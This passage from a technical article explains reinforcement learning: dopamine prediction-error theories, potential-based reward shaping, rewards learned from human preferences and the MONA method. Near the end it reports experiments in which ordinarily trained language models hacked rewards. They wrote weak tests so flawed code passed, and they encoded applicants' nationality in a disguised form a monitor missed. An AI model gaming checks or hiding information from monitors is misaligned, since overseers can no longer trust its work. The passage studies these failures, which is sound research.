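
Mikhael and colleagues attribute the lasting error to the animal's uncertainty about its position. An animal that doesn't know exactly how close the reward is has to average the values of the states it might be in. On an exponential curve, this average is too high. Suppose an animal in state 2 is about to enter state 3, but its forecast is so vague that it gives equal weight to the values of states 1 and 5. It estimates the value of state 3 as (0.656 + 1)/2 = 0.828 instead of 0.81. The TD error is 0.9 × 0.828 − 0.729 = +0.016, even though all the stored values are correct. Once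 the animal arrives, it can see where it is, and the estimate falls back to 0.81.

Ordinary TD learning would respond to this error by raising the value of state 2. It would end up with no errors, but all its values would be too high. Mikhael and colleagues assume that the brain instead subtracts a correction when the better estimate arrives, which keeps the values correct and leaves the error in place. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, with standard deviation l before arrival and s afterwards, the remaining error is

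δ = (exp[(ln γ)²(l² − s²)/2] − 1) × V

With γ = 0.9, l = 3 steps and s = 1 step, the error is about 4.5% of the value. As long as l and s stay the same, the error rises in proportion to value, so the dopamine ramps seen in rats in the maze do not prove that dopamine signals value itself. If the animal gets no new information about its position, l equals s and there is no ramp.

To test this, Mikhael and colleagues gradually darkened the virtual track as mice moved along it. The mice should gain less information at each step as the track darkens, so dopamine should first rise and then fall. The researchers recorded this "bump". As predicted, dopamine was also higher during the rise than it was on a track that stayed bright. The experiment supports the role of visual information, but it does not directly show that the brain makes the correction the explanation depends on.

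Averaging across trials can also create an apparent ramp. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, noted that dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so their firing can rise much further than it can fall. If a reward comes half the time, prediction errors of +0.5 and −0.5 should average to zero. If the negative errors appear in the firing at only a fifth of their true size, the average is +0.2. As learning carries these errors back to earlier moments, the average over many trials can rise steadily toward the reward. This explanation requires lasting uncertainty about the reward, so it can't easily explain ramps before a reward that always comes.

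### Looking back from the reward

All these explanations assume that animals learn to predict forward from a cue. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong and colleagues (2022) argue that animals learn mainly by looking back from a reward to its possible causes. In their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), dopamine reflects how strongly an event is associated with a later reward or other important event. They report eight tests that they say contradict TD learning and fit ANCCR in every animal.

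*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) describes the central step. The animal learns how often a cue c came before a reward r, and then uses Bayes' rule to work out how often the reward follows the cue:

p(r|c) = p(c|r) × p(r)/p(c)

Suppose a tone sounds 100 times in a session and comes before each of the 50 rewards. Then p(c|r) is 1 and p(r)/p(c) is 50/100, so a reward follows half the tones.

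In ANCCR, each event leaves a memory trace that fades as exp(−t/T), which limits how far back an animal can look. The strength of an association depends on the cue's trace at the moment of reward, minus the trace's average over all times. When rewards come often, T is short, because the likely cause of a reward is then recent.

In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) used this idea to predict when ramps would appear. Their mice heard an eight-second tone and got sugar water one second after it ended. The pitch either stayed the same or changed steadily, and the mice could use the change to judge how close the reward was. The gap between a reward and the next tone averaged either 8 or 55 seconds.

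In their simulations, T was a fifth of the average time between rewards, so it was 3.4 seconds with short gaps and 12.8 seconds with long ones. The tone starts nine seconds before the reward. When the reward arrives, the trace of the tone's start has faded to 0.07 with short gaps but only to 0.50 with long ones. Subtracting the average trace, which is 0.2 in both cases, gives the start of the tone a negative association with reward when gaps are short (−0.13) and a positive one when they are long (0.30). The last change in pitch in the simulations, two seconds before the reward, has a positive association in both cases (0.36 and 0.66). ANCCR also adjusts for overlap between cues, and the full simulations produced a ramp only with short gaps.

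In the experiment, dopamine ramped only when the gaps were short and the pitch changed. Ramps appeared on the first day of this combination and disappeared on the first day of the next combination. A second group of mice, trained in a different order, gave the same result. Even within a session, ramps tended to be weaker after longer gaps. In a virtual corridor, ramps again appeared only with short gaps, although the change took longer. The mice behaved similarly with and without ramps, so the experiment gives no sign that ramps directly increase motivation.

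The simulations did not match every detail. With short gaps, the simulated response to the start of the tone was negative, but the response in mice was small and positive. Floeder and colleagues suggest that the mice had already learned to attend to the tone during earlier training with long gaps.

### Replies from the TD side

Uncertainty about position can explain why a constant tone produced no ramp. It doesn't explain the effect of the gap, because the changing tone carried the same information after short and long gaps. A TD account could still explain this effect if animals discount more steeply when rewards come often. In Mikhael and colleagues' formula, the ramp depends on the square of ln γ. If the discount per step fell from 10% to 2%, the ramp would shrink about 27-fold relative to value, so a moderate change in discounting could make it too small to detect. This calculation comes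 from neither paper.

Floeder and colleagues object that it is unclear why the gap should change discounting in the dopamine system. They also point out that the direction of the change depends on the model. If dopamine represents value, shorter gaps must make discounting steeper, but one TD model would require weaker discounting. They acknowledge that they did not design their experiment to decide between the theories.

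Qian, Burrell and colleagues tested the two theories by adding rewards between trials. The original cue's effect weakened more when these extra rewards came without a cue than when they had their own. TD explains this because an uncued reward can come at any moment, which makes waiting more valuable, so the original cue raises value by less. The backward-looking theory doesn't obviously explain the difference, because the original cue precedes the same share of rewards in both cases. The commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) concludes that dopamine does signal TD errors, calculated from what the animal believes is happening in the task.

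*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends ANCCR by suggesting that animals may treat two cues as partly interchangeable if both come before the same kind of reward. Extra rewards with their own cue would then help preserve the association between cues and reward, while extra rewards without a cue would weaken it.

ANCCR also predicts that the amount an animal learns from each reward grows in proportion to the time between rewards. If rewards come ten times less often, the animal should need only a tenth as many to learn the same amount. "Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning" reports this pattern in experiments. TD learning with a fixed learning rate doesn't predict it, but TD learning could reproduce it if the learning rate depended on the time between rewards.

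### A circuit that compares successive values

Neurons that may calculate the TD error provide more direct evidence for TD. In the preprint *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) studied D1 neurons in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. These neurons carry one type of dopamine receptor and in turn influence the dopamine neurons.

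The researchers first trained mice with an artificial reward, using light to stimulate dopamine fibres shortly after an odour. Dopamine neurons gradually came to respond to the odour, and their activity dipped when the stimulation did not follow. Both changes were small, at about 5% of the response to unexpected water. D1 neurons also became more active after the odour but did not respond to the dopamine itself, a pattern expected of a signal of predicted value.

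Campbell and colleagues then stimulated D1 neurons directly in untrained mice, using seven patterns of light pulses. The D1 neurons followed each pattern closely. Dopamine instead rose when their activity began and dipped when it stopped. During steady stimulation it settled below its baseline. A signal that reported only the rate of change would have returned to the baseline, but a TD error would not. In continuous time, without reward, the TD error is

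δ = dV/dt + (ln γ)V

The second term is negative when γ is below 1, so a steady value gives a negative error. A γ of 0.53 per second best fit the firing of dopamine neurons. One earlier study of mice had estimated 0.56, but another had found about 0.9. Over the three seconds in Amo and colleagues' experiment, discounting would reduce a reward to 15% of its value at γ = 0.53 and to 73% at γ = 0.9.

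Because the mice were untrained, the comparison of successive values appears to be wired into the brain. The circuit also contributes to learning from natural rewards. When the researchers silenced this part of the nucleus accumbens in mice trained with water, dopamine neurons responded much more strongly to the expected water and less to the odour that signalled it.

The equation also limits which value profiles can produce a ramp. If D1 activity rose in a straight line, like the values in Value-Ramp, dV/dt would stay constant while the negative term grew, so dopamine would fall. Exponential activity with the same γ would keep dopamine constant. For dopamine to ramp, D1 activity must curve upward more sharply than this exponential, or another input must add to the signal. Measuring γ in this circuit after short and long gaps between rewards would show whether a change in discounting can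 explain the ramps that Floeder and colleagues found.

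## The bicycle that rode in circles: adding reward for progress

In a mouse's brain, a rise in predicted value produces a burst of dopamine. A designer can give an artificial agent a similar signal from outside by adding a small reward each time it makes progress. Researchers call this reward shaping, a term from animal training. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives the example of training a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, and only later for bringing them.

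Shaping can save a lot of time, because the agent gets useful feedback before value has travelled back from the goal. But if the designer rewards progress in the wrong way, the agent can collect more reward by never reaching the goal.

### Two agents that never finished

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. It first had to learn to balance. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes this task in more detail. At each step the agent received the bicycle's lean and the angle of the handlebars, along with how fast these were changing, and chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. The only feedback was a punishment for falling over. In one agent's first 151 attempts, the longest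 ride was 7 metres. On average, agents fell about 500 times before they could balance for 1,000 seconds.

The agent then also had to ride to a distant goal. Randløv and Alstrøm, quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), report that they first rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward while it approached the goal and losing nothing while it moved away. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually solved the full task.

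Parr describes a similar failure in robot soccer. The natural reward is for scoring, but goals are rare at first, so the designer adds a reward for getting the ball. The agent then "vibrates" beside the ball, touching it again and again, and never tries to score. Parr's account of the bicycle differs from the original because he says the extra reward was for balancing. That could also cause circling, because an agent rewarded for every second upright has little reason to risk a turn toward its destination.

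Loops like this can also arise when no designer has added rewards for progress. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, an agent in a racing game went around in circles instead of finishing, because the game's own reward function did not prioritize finishing.

### What a loop is worth

Suppose an agent is ten steps from a goal worth 10. The designer adds a reward of 1 for each step toward the goal and nothing for a step away, and γ is 0.99. If the agent steps forward and back forever, it collects 1 on every second step:

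1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

The table compares this loop with two other routes. The last column uses a different extra reward, explained below.

| Route from ten steps away | Goal reward only | Plus 1 per step forward | Plus change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | **9.1** | 18.7 | **19.1** |
| Back and forth at the start | 0 | 50.3 | 10.0 |
| To within one step of the goal, then back and forth | 0 | **54.1** | 10.0 |

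If the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step forward, the best policy is to walk almost to the goal and then step back and forth in front of it. Under these rewards, the true value peaks just before the goal. The agent learns these values correctly, so more training will not fix the problem.

This calculation explains why an agent would avoid the goal, but not why the bicycle circled near its start. Riding straight ahead would have earned reward on every step instead of about half of them. Perhaps a steady curve was an easy way to stay upright, and the agent found it before anything better.

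A larger goal reward can stop the agent from circling. Here it would have to be more than about 49, or more than about 499 at γ = 0.999, because later laps count for more. Without discounting, no finite goal reward is enough. In Klassen's example, each step has a reward of −1, a step in the right direction earns an extra 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. A step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so after 100 such pairs the agent has earned as much as it would get for reaching the goal, and every further pair adds more.

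### Paying for the change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that do not come from a potential function. Their solution is to give each state a number Φ(s), the potential, and to pay the agent for the discounted change:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives F in addition to the ordinary reward. It gains by moving to a state with a higher potential, but it loses that gain when it leaves.

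In the last column of the table, Φ is minus the number of steps to the goal. Moving from ten steps away to nine earns 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09, and moving back loses 0.90. This leaves a small gain, so a single lap does not look bad. However, the loop's discounted total over all time is only 10, and the agent would get the same extra 10 on any other route.

The reason is that the extra rewards cancel along a path. Over three steps, the discounted total is

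[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in the middle cancel, just as the value estimates do in a sum of TD errors. If the path ends in a state with potential 0, or continues forever under discounting, all that remains is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent started. For any policy, the values with shaping (V′ and Q′) are therefore

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

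Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The values of all actions in a state drop by the same amount, so the advantages and the best action don't change. Because this holds for every policy, the ranking of policies from a given starting state doesn't change either. A policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped rewards is just as close to optimal for the original task.

### What the theorem requires

This proof assumes that the potential depends only on the state, stays fixed, and is bounded. The shaping formula must also use the same discount factor as the agent. Parr notes that designers sometimes leave γ out, which can bring the original problem back. Suppose γ is 0.99, a state next to a goal worth 10 has a potential of 20, the goal has a potential of 0, and the agent can stand still. With the correct formula, entering the goal earns 10 − 20 = −10, while standing still forever earns −0.2 per step,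 or −20 in total after discounting, so the agent enters the goal. Without γ in the formula, standing still earns 0, so the agent stays where it is.

If an episode can end in several states, all of them need a potential of 0. Otherwise the agent's return includes γᵀΦ(s), where s is the final state and T is the number of steps. An agent that crashes in a state with a high potential could then earn more than one that reaches the goal. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same rule to episodes that the designer cuts off after a fixed number of steps. The rule matters less in longer episodes because the final potential is discounted more. At γ = 0.99, 61% of it remains after 50 steps, but only 0.004% after 1,000.

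Without discounting, the task must also have a final state that gives no further reward and that the agent is certain to reach under every policy. Otherwise returns may be infinite, and comparing them makes no sense.

The second half of the theorem is about necessity. According to Ng and colleagues, any extra reward that is not a difference in potential may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the task. The reason is easiest to see without discounting. If the extra reward adds up to zero around every loop, its total between two states is the same along every route, so the designer can use that total as a potential. If the total around some loop is not zero, it changes the best policy in at least one task that someone could construct.

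Other extra rewards can still be safe in a particular task. In the table's example, a reward of 1 per step forward would be safe if the goal were worth 100, but a designer could only know this by comparing the goal with the loop. Ng and colleagues also allow the designer to multiply all rewards by a positive number, which does not change the best policy in any task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) described the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

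### The potential as a guess at the value function

Since V′ = V − Φ, the designer's choice of Φ acts as a guess at the shape of the value function, and the agent only has to learn the difference between that guess and V.

If Φ in the five-state corridor equals the correct discounted values, from 0.656 to 1, a step right from state 3 gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and leaving state 5 gives 1 − 1 = 0. A step left from state 3 gives 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.15, which is exactly the advantage of that action. The agent has no values left to learn, because the remaining value is 0 everywhere under the best policy, and it can recognise the best action by its immediate reward. In a random environment, it has to average this reward over several attempts. RUDDER is designed to achieve the same effect by giving reward as its prediction changes, but it learns its predictions from complete episodes.

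A designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train an agent. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues approximated these values on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time. The agent makes about 0.8 steps of progress per attempt, so dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 estimates the number of attempts needed, and the potential is the negative of this estimate. Ng and colleagues also tried half this potential, which leaves about half of the value for the agent to learn.

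In another version, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential then depended on how many flags it had already collected. If n is that number and t is an estimate of how many steps the agent would need to reach the goal directly, the formula is

Φ = −(4.5 − n)t/5

For example, this gives −t/2 when the agent has collected two flags. A potential based only on distance to the goal would give the agent no credit for a detour to a flag.

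Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that an agent with a table of values can get the same benefit without any extra reward by adding Φ(s) to the starting value of every action in state s. Wiewiora compares two agents that go through the same sequence of experiences, one with shaping rewards and the other with Φ added to its starting values. Their estimates differ by Φ at the start. Whenever the estimates differ by Φ, both agents have the same TD error and change their estimates by the same amount, so the difference is still Φ after every update.

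The two agents also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on differences between action values. This condition holds for an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and for one that does so except for occasional random moves. The proof covers Q-learning, and Wiewiora extends the result to other TD methods, including those with eligibility traces.

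This equivalence also helps explain how shaping affects the speed of learning. The agent's initial error is the difference between V and Φ, and TD tends to remove rough errors faster than smooth ones. A potential with the right overall shape but inaccurate details would therefore leave mostly errors that disappear quickly. A smooth potential that is wrong over a large area could leave the errors that take longest to remove. Bordelon and colleagues report that reward shaping can improve the course of learning and the plateaus where the error stops falling.

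### When the potential points the wrong way

A false peak in Φ works like a false peak in the starting values. Suppose the potential in the corridor is correct except at state 3, where it is 1.2 instead of 0.81. An agent in state 4 earns 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.18 for stepping back to state 3 and 0 for stepping forward to state 5, so going back looks better at first.

When the agent leaves state 3, it loses 0.39 if it goes right and more if it goes left. Once it has learned that it loses more than 0.2 whichever way it leaves, the discounted loss outweighs the gain of 0.18 and it stops turning back. In a corridor this takes only a few visits. In a large environment, the agent may have to visit many states around the peak and try every action there before it explores elsewhere. Parr points out that a terrible potential can waste exploration and slow learning, but the damage is limited because the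 best policy remains the same.

Value-Ramp would keep a peak in the value function if a permanent bonus supported it. Potential-based shaping avoids such a peak by subtracting the bonus when the agent leaves the state that gave it.

The overall height of the starting values also matters. If they are too low, the first action that brings any improvement looks better than all the untried ones, so the agent keeps repeating it and depends on random moves to find the goal. Wiewiora cites earlier results that this can take time exponential in the number of states and actions. If the starting values are high enough and the environment is deterministic, the agent first reaches the goal in polynomial time. The choice of Φ can therefore greatly affect training time, even though it never changes the optimal policy.

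A neural network makes the effect harder to predict. A designer can set each starting value in a table, but a network's starting values depend on its random initial parameters, and training on one state changes the values of others. Shaping may be most useful here, since adding a reward is easier than fitting the network to Φ in advance. The theorem still holds for the task, but it does not establish whether the network will find the best policy or how long the search will take.

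### Choosing the size of the potential

Recent methods derive potentials from recorded demonstrations, sequences of subgoals or rules written in formal logic. Another approach is to have a language model write the reward code. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes hand-designed rewards as expensive, hard to tune and often misaligned with what the designer wants. Code written by a language model need not base rewards on changes in potential, so it can also reward an agent for going in circles.

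Müller and Kudenko asked a narrower question. If a designer already knows which states are better, how large should the potential be? They looked at the first time an agent with equal starting values tries an action. If Q₀ is the starting value, the action's estimate rises when

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀

Ideally, the estimate rises after a good action and falls after a bad one. In a first test on a 25 × 25 grid, the agent received the optimal values as its potential. Even so, it did not learn the task within 100,000 steps when its starting values were 1 or −1. With starting values of 0, it learned quickly, although its performance took longer to settle.

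With initial estimates of −1 and γ = 0.95, the condition means that an action's estimate rises if its shaped reward is above −0.05. A wrong move 15 or more steps from the goal meets this condition, so its estimate rises and the agent tends to repeat it. With initial estimates of 1, even the best actions lose value at first, so the agent keeps switching to others.

A potential that rises in a straight line can cause a similar problem. The shortest route across this grid has 48 steps. Suppose Φ rises evenly from 0 at the start toward 1 at the goal. With γ = 0.95, once the agent has taken 20 steps, every further step forward except the last earns a negative extra reward, because discounting takes away more than the step adds. The best policy doesn't change, but an agent whose value estimates start at 0 will rate untried actions above the forward steps it has tried.

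Müller and Kudenko therefore use an exponential potential, 32 to the power of Φ. On the same route, this grows by about 7.5% per step, while the optimal discounted value grows by about 5.3%, so every step forward earns a positive extra reward. Whether the extra reward is positive depends only on the growth rate, so a designer can scale the whole potential down. That may be useful, because a potential larger than the goal reward makes the first arrival at the goal look like a loss.

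They also add a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. If each step gives a reward of −1, γ is 0.95 and all starting values are 0, the constant is −20. Each step that doesn't reach a final state then gives an extra 0.95 × (−20) + 20 = 1, which cancels the −1. They tested starting values of −1, 0 and 1 on a grid with this reward and on another with a reward only at the goal. For each starting value, the agent learned the task within 250,000 steps only with the constant calculated from their formula.

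With a reward of −1 per step, however, some runs with the correct constant failed completely. Ending an episode now gave an extra reward of 20, even if the time limit had ended it. The agent's state did not include the time left, so it learned to associate this reward with whichever ordinary square it was on when time ran out. In some runs, the agent kept returning to such a square and never learned to reach the goal. Longer episodes would help, because the agent would be more likely to find the goal before the time limit.

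Müller and Kudenko then trained DQN agents on two standard tasks, with ten runs for each setting. In Cart Pole, the agent has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart and earns 1 per step. The potential was highest when the pole was vertical. Agents learned faster and better than without shaping when the constant added to the potential was zero or positive, but almost completely failed when it was negative. At γ = 0.99, a constant of −100 adds 1 to the reward for every ordinary step and 100 to the reward for the step that ends the episode, usually because the pole has fallen. With discounting, an extra 1 per step forever is worth the same as 100 now, but an untrained agent receives the 100 first.

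In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, each step gave a reward of −1 and the potential was the car's speed. Agents reliably reached the top only with constants of 0 and −100, and −100 gave the best results. This time the large reward at the end helped the agent, because the only way to end an episode before the time limit was to reach the goal. Although the limit was only 200 steps, the runs did not get stuck on it as they had on the grid.

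## Reward that already contains value: means taken for ends, and one-step training

Randløv and Alstrøm wrote the bicycle's misleading reward by hand. For tasks that are hard to put into a formula, such as holding a helpful conversation, developers often use a program that learns the reward from human judgements. But people tend to rate an agent highly when it is close to success, so the learned reward may already contain value. An agent that can collect this reward at every step may then earn more by staying close to success than by succeeding.

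### How expected success gets into the reward

The usual method is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two short segments of behaviour and pick the better one, and a program fits a reward function r̂ to their choices. It assumes that people tend to prefer the segment with the higher total reward:

P(first segment preferred) = σ(total r̂ of first − total r̂ of second)

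The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns the difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

People also care about what will happen after the segment ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) gives the example of a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike it and want to stay healthy. In the second case, health is her terminal goal, which she wants for its own sake, and eating vegetables is an instrumental goal, a means to that end. An assistant that wrongly assumes she prefers the taste will cook more vegetables, when she might have been happier with a healthier ice cream.

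Marklund and colleagues prove that the usual method can confuse the two. They assume that people judge a segment by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. When people compare two single steps from the same state, the reward at the starting state is the same for both, so the choice depends only on the difference in value between the two states that follow. The method attributes this difference to reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward therefore equals value plus a constant. The proof holds for any values that people assign to states, so their mistaken expectations end up in the learned reward too. With longer segments, the learned reward mixes reward and value.

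### Staying one step from the goal

Suppose that reaching a goal pays 1 and ends the task. People who see the agent in the state before the goal expect it to succeed, so the learned reward pays 0.9 each time the agent enters that state or stays there for another step. With γ = 0.9, the two options have the following returns, counted from the payment on arrival:

Stay forever: 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9² × 0.9 + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9

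Move on to the goal: 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8

A far-sighted agent therefore stays where it is and never reaches the goal. A much smaller reward would have the same effect. Once the agent is in the state, staying forever is worth p/(1 − γ) if each step gives a reward of p, while moving on is worth 1. The agent stays if p is above 1 − γ, which is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The agent that stepped back and forth in front of its goal had the same problem, but here no designer chose to reward progress.

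### When a small confusion is costly

Marklund and colleagues analyse a task that never ends, in which people want the highest average reward per step. It has three states:

- The "common state" gives a reward of 0. When the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with only a small probability ε.
- The "instrumental goal" comes next and gives −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The "terminal goal" gives a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

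With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on takes 102 steps per round on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible average. If the learned reward is correct except that it pays 5 at the instrumental goal, staying there appears to earn 5 per step and always moving on appears to earn only (5 + 100)/102 = 1.03 per step, so an agent trained on this reward will stay.

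Marklund and colleagues define the degree of confusion, β, as the share of value in the mixture:

learned reward = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

Multiplying this reward by a positive number or adding a constant makes no difference. Because the task never ends, a state's value is how much more than the long-run average the agent can expect to earn starting from it. The table shows values relative to the common state.

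| State | Reward | Value | Learned reward, β = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

The instrumental goal is worth almost as much as the terminal goal because it is only one step away. At β = 3%, staying there earns 1.9 per step in learned reward, while a full round earns 1.0 per step. In this example, the agent starts to prefer staying when β is just over 2%.

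Their main theorem states that for any fixed degree of confusion, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε will make the agent choose the worst policy. In a given environment, though, some confusion can be harmless. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, for example, a β of 1% does no damage. But if the learned reward consists entirely of value, M only has to exceed about 1.01 at the same ε for the confusion to do damage. That covers almost every case in which the terminal goal is worth reaching.

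The example suggests that an environment is sensitive to this confusion when it has two kinds of states. Some give a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Others have a high value but a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often or remain there. Marklund and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with learned rewards in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key, but instead climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

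They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who practise resisting a compulsion for longer and longer periods. If the therapist receives the learned reward for each short success, it may keep repeating short exercises, because a cured patient would leave and bring no further reward. Similarly, if people want an agent to shut down, rewarding steps toward shutdown could give it a reason to keep running and repeat those steps.

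These two cases are hypothetical, and the theorem covers only the three-state task. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They leave a more general theorem to future research.

### Paying for changes in value

Rewarding the level of value causes the trouble, but human judgements can also reflect how an action changes value. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two segments from a task in which each step gives a reward of −1. In one, the agent takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other, two bad steps. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts no preference. Most people would probably prefer the first.

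Knox and colleagues therefore assume that people judge a segment by its total advantage. They measure advantage against the best policy, so it is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any worse action. On preferences they collected from people in a grid world, this model predicted choices better than total reward did, and it led to policies that better matched people's interests.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, then asked what happens if people judge by advantage but the program treats what it learns as reward. If the program learns the advantage exactly, using it as reward has the same effect as shaping the original reward with the optimal values as the potential, so the best policies stay the same.

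In the example with γ = 0.9, the state before the goal has a correct value of 1, because the agent can collect the goal's reward on its next step. Waiting for one step reduces this to 0.9, so waiting has an advantage of −0.1 and moving on has an advantage of 0. If the agent receives these advantages as its reward, waiting forever is worth −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1, so it moves on.

The advantage subtracts the value of the current state from the value of what follows, as does the extra reward in potential-based shaping. A reward based on the value itself omits this subtraction, so the agent can collect the same value again and again.

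Whether the program learns the level of value or changes in value depends on the form of its reward function and on which segments people compare, as well as on their judgement. When people compare two single steps from the same state, both models of human choice predict the same preferences, because the value of the starting state cancels. Marklund and colleagues analyse a reward function with one number per state, which can represent the level of value but not a change that depends on the previous state. Knox and colleagues use a separate number for each action in each state, so their program can learn the changes when people compare segments that start in different states.

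Even then, comparisons between segments of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every step. If the learned advantages in the example are all 0.2 too high, staying gives a reward of 0.1 per step and is worth 1 in total, while moving on gives 0.2 once, so the agent stays again. If the advantages are all too low, every extra step lowers the total reward, and the agent may prefer to end the task quickly, even in a bad way.

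Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds, using simulated preferences. They compared an agent that used the learned advantage as a reward with one that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, Knox and colleagues had correctly predicted which agent would do better, based on whether the agent could gain reward by going around a loop and whether the best policy ever ended the task. Adding steps with a reward of 0 after the end of the task brought the learned advantage of the best action closer to 0, but did not completely remove the error.

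A constant has no effect on an agent that takes the action with the highest learned advantage. Knox and colleagues argue that this is how developers have trained chatbots such as ChatGPT. Although a conversation has many turns, the training treats each reply as a separate task, so γ is effectively 0 between replies. Ignoring later turns is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward, but an advantage already accounts for them, so the reply with the highest advantage is the best one.

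### Training one step at a time

An agent that maximises only its next reward also reaches the goal in the first example, because moving on gives 1 and staying gives 0.9. If the learned reward rises steadily toward the goal, the agent can follow it from further away. A reward for the level of value can therefore guide a one-step agent even when it misleads a far-sighted one. But the one-step agent would still get stuck at a state whose reward was wrongly set higher than its neighbours'. If the state before the goal gave 1.1, both agents would stay there.

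Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned one-step training into a safety method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer, such as a person or a model trained on human judgements, rates each action by how useful it looks for the rest of the task. The agent then chooses the action with the highest sum of two payments:

immediate reward + overseer's approval

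The researchers split each run into single steps and train the agent on each step using only that step's two rewards. Unlike TD and Monte Carlo learning, this method does not credit later rewards to earlier actions. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer sees why each step is useful.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in an unwanted way that takes a combination of at least two steps. Under ordinary training, the final reward reinforces the earlier step that made it possible, even if no one understood that step. Under MONA, the later reward can't reinforce the first step, and an overseer who sees no benefit in that step won't give it extra approval. The overseer therefore doesn't have to recognise the step as harmful.

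Good approval can make up for the lack of foresight in training. If the approval equals the expected return after the action under an optimal policy, the immediate reward plus the approval equals the optimal Q, and MONA finds an optimal policy. If the approval equals the expected return when the overseer takes over after the action, the agent does at least as well as the overseer. MONA is not limited to imitation, because at each step the agent can choose a better action than the overseer would have.

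### MONA against ordinary training

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three environments. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. In these two, both training methods received the same rewards, but only ordinary training let the second reward influence the first step.

In the first environment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training produced tests that were too easy and code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was higher than MONA's, but its code did worse on tests the model had never seen. The researchers ran each method ten times. To leave room for improvement, they told the model to act as a bad programmer, which may have affected what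 it learned.

The second environment used invented loan applications. The model had to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject it from the summary alone. By design, the "correct" decisions matched nationality every time and matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could earn at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

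MONA reached about this level. Ordinary training exceeded it, because the model learned to pass on the applicant's nationality in a disguised form the monitor did not detect. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinarily trained model's performance dropped sharply, while MONA's stayed the same. In one experiment, they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and the results were similar. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before training, so the monitor's penalty probably had little effect.

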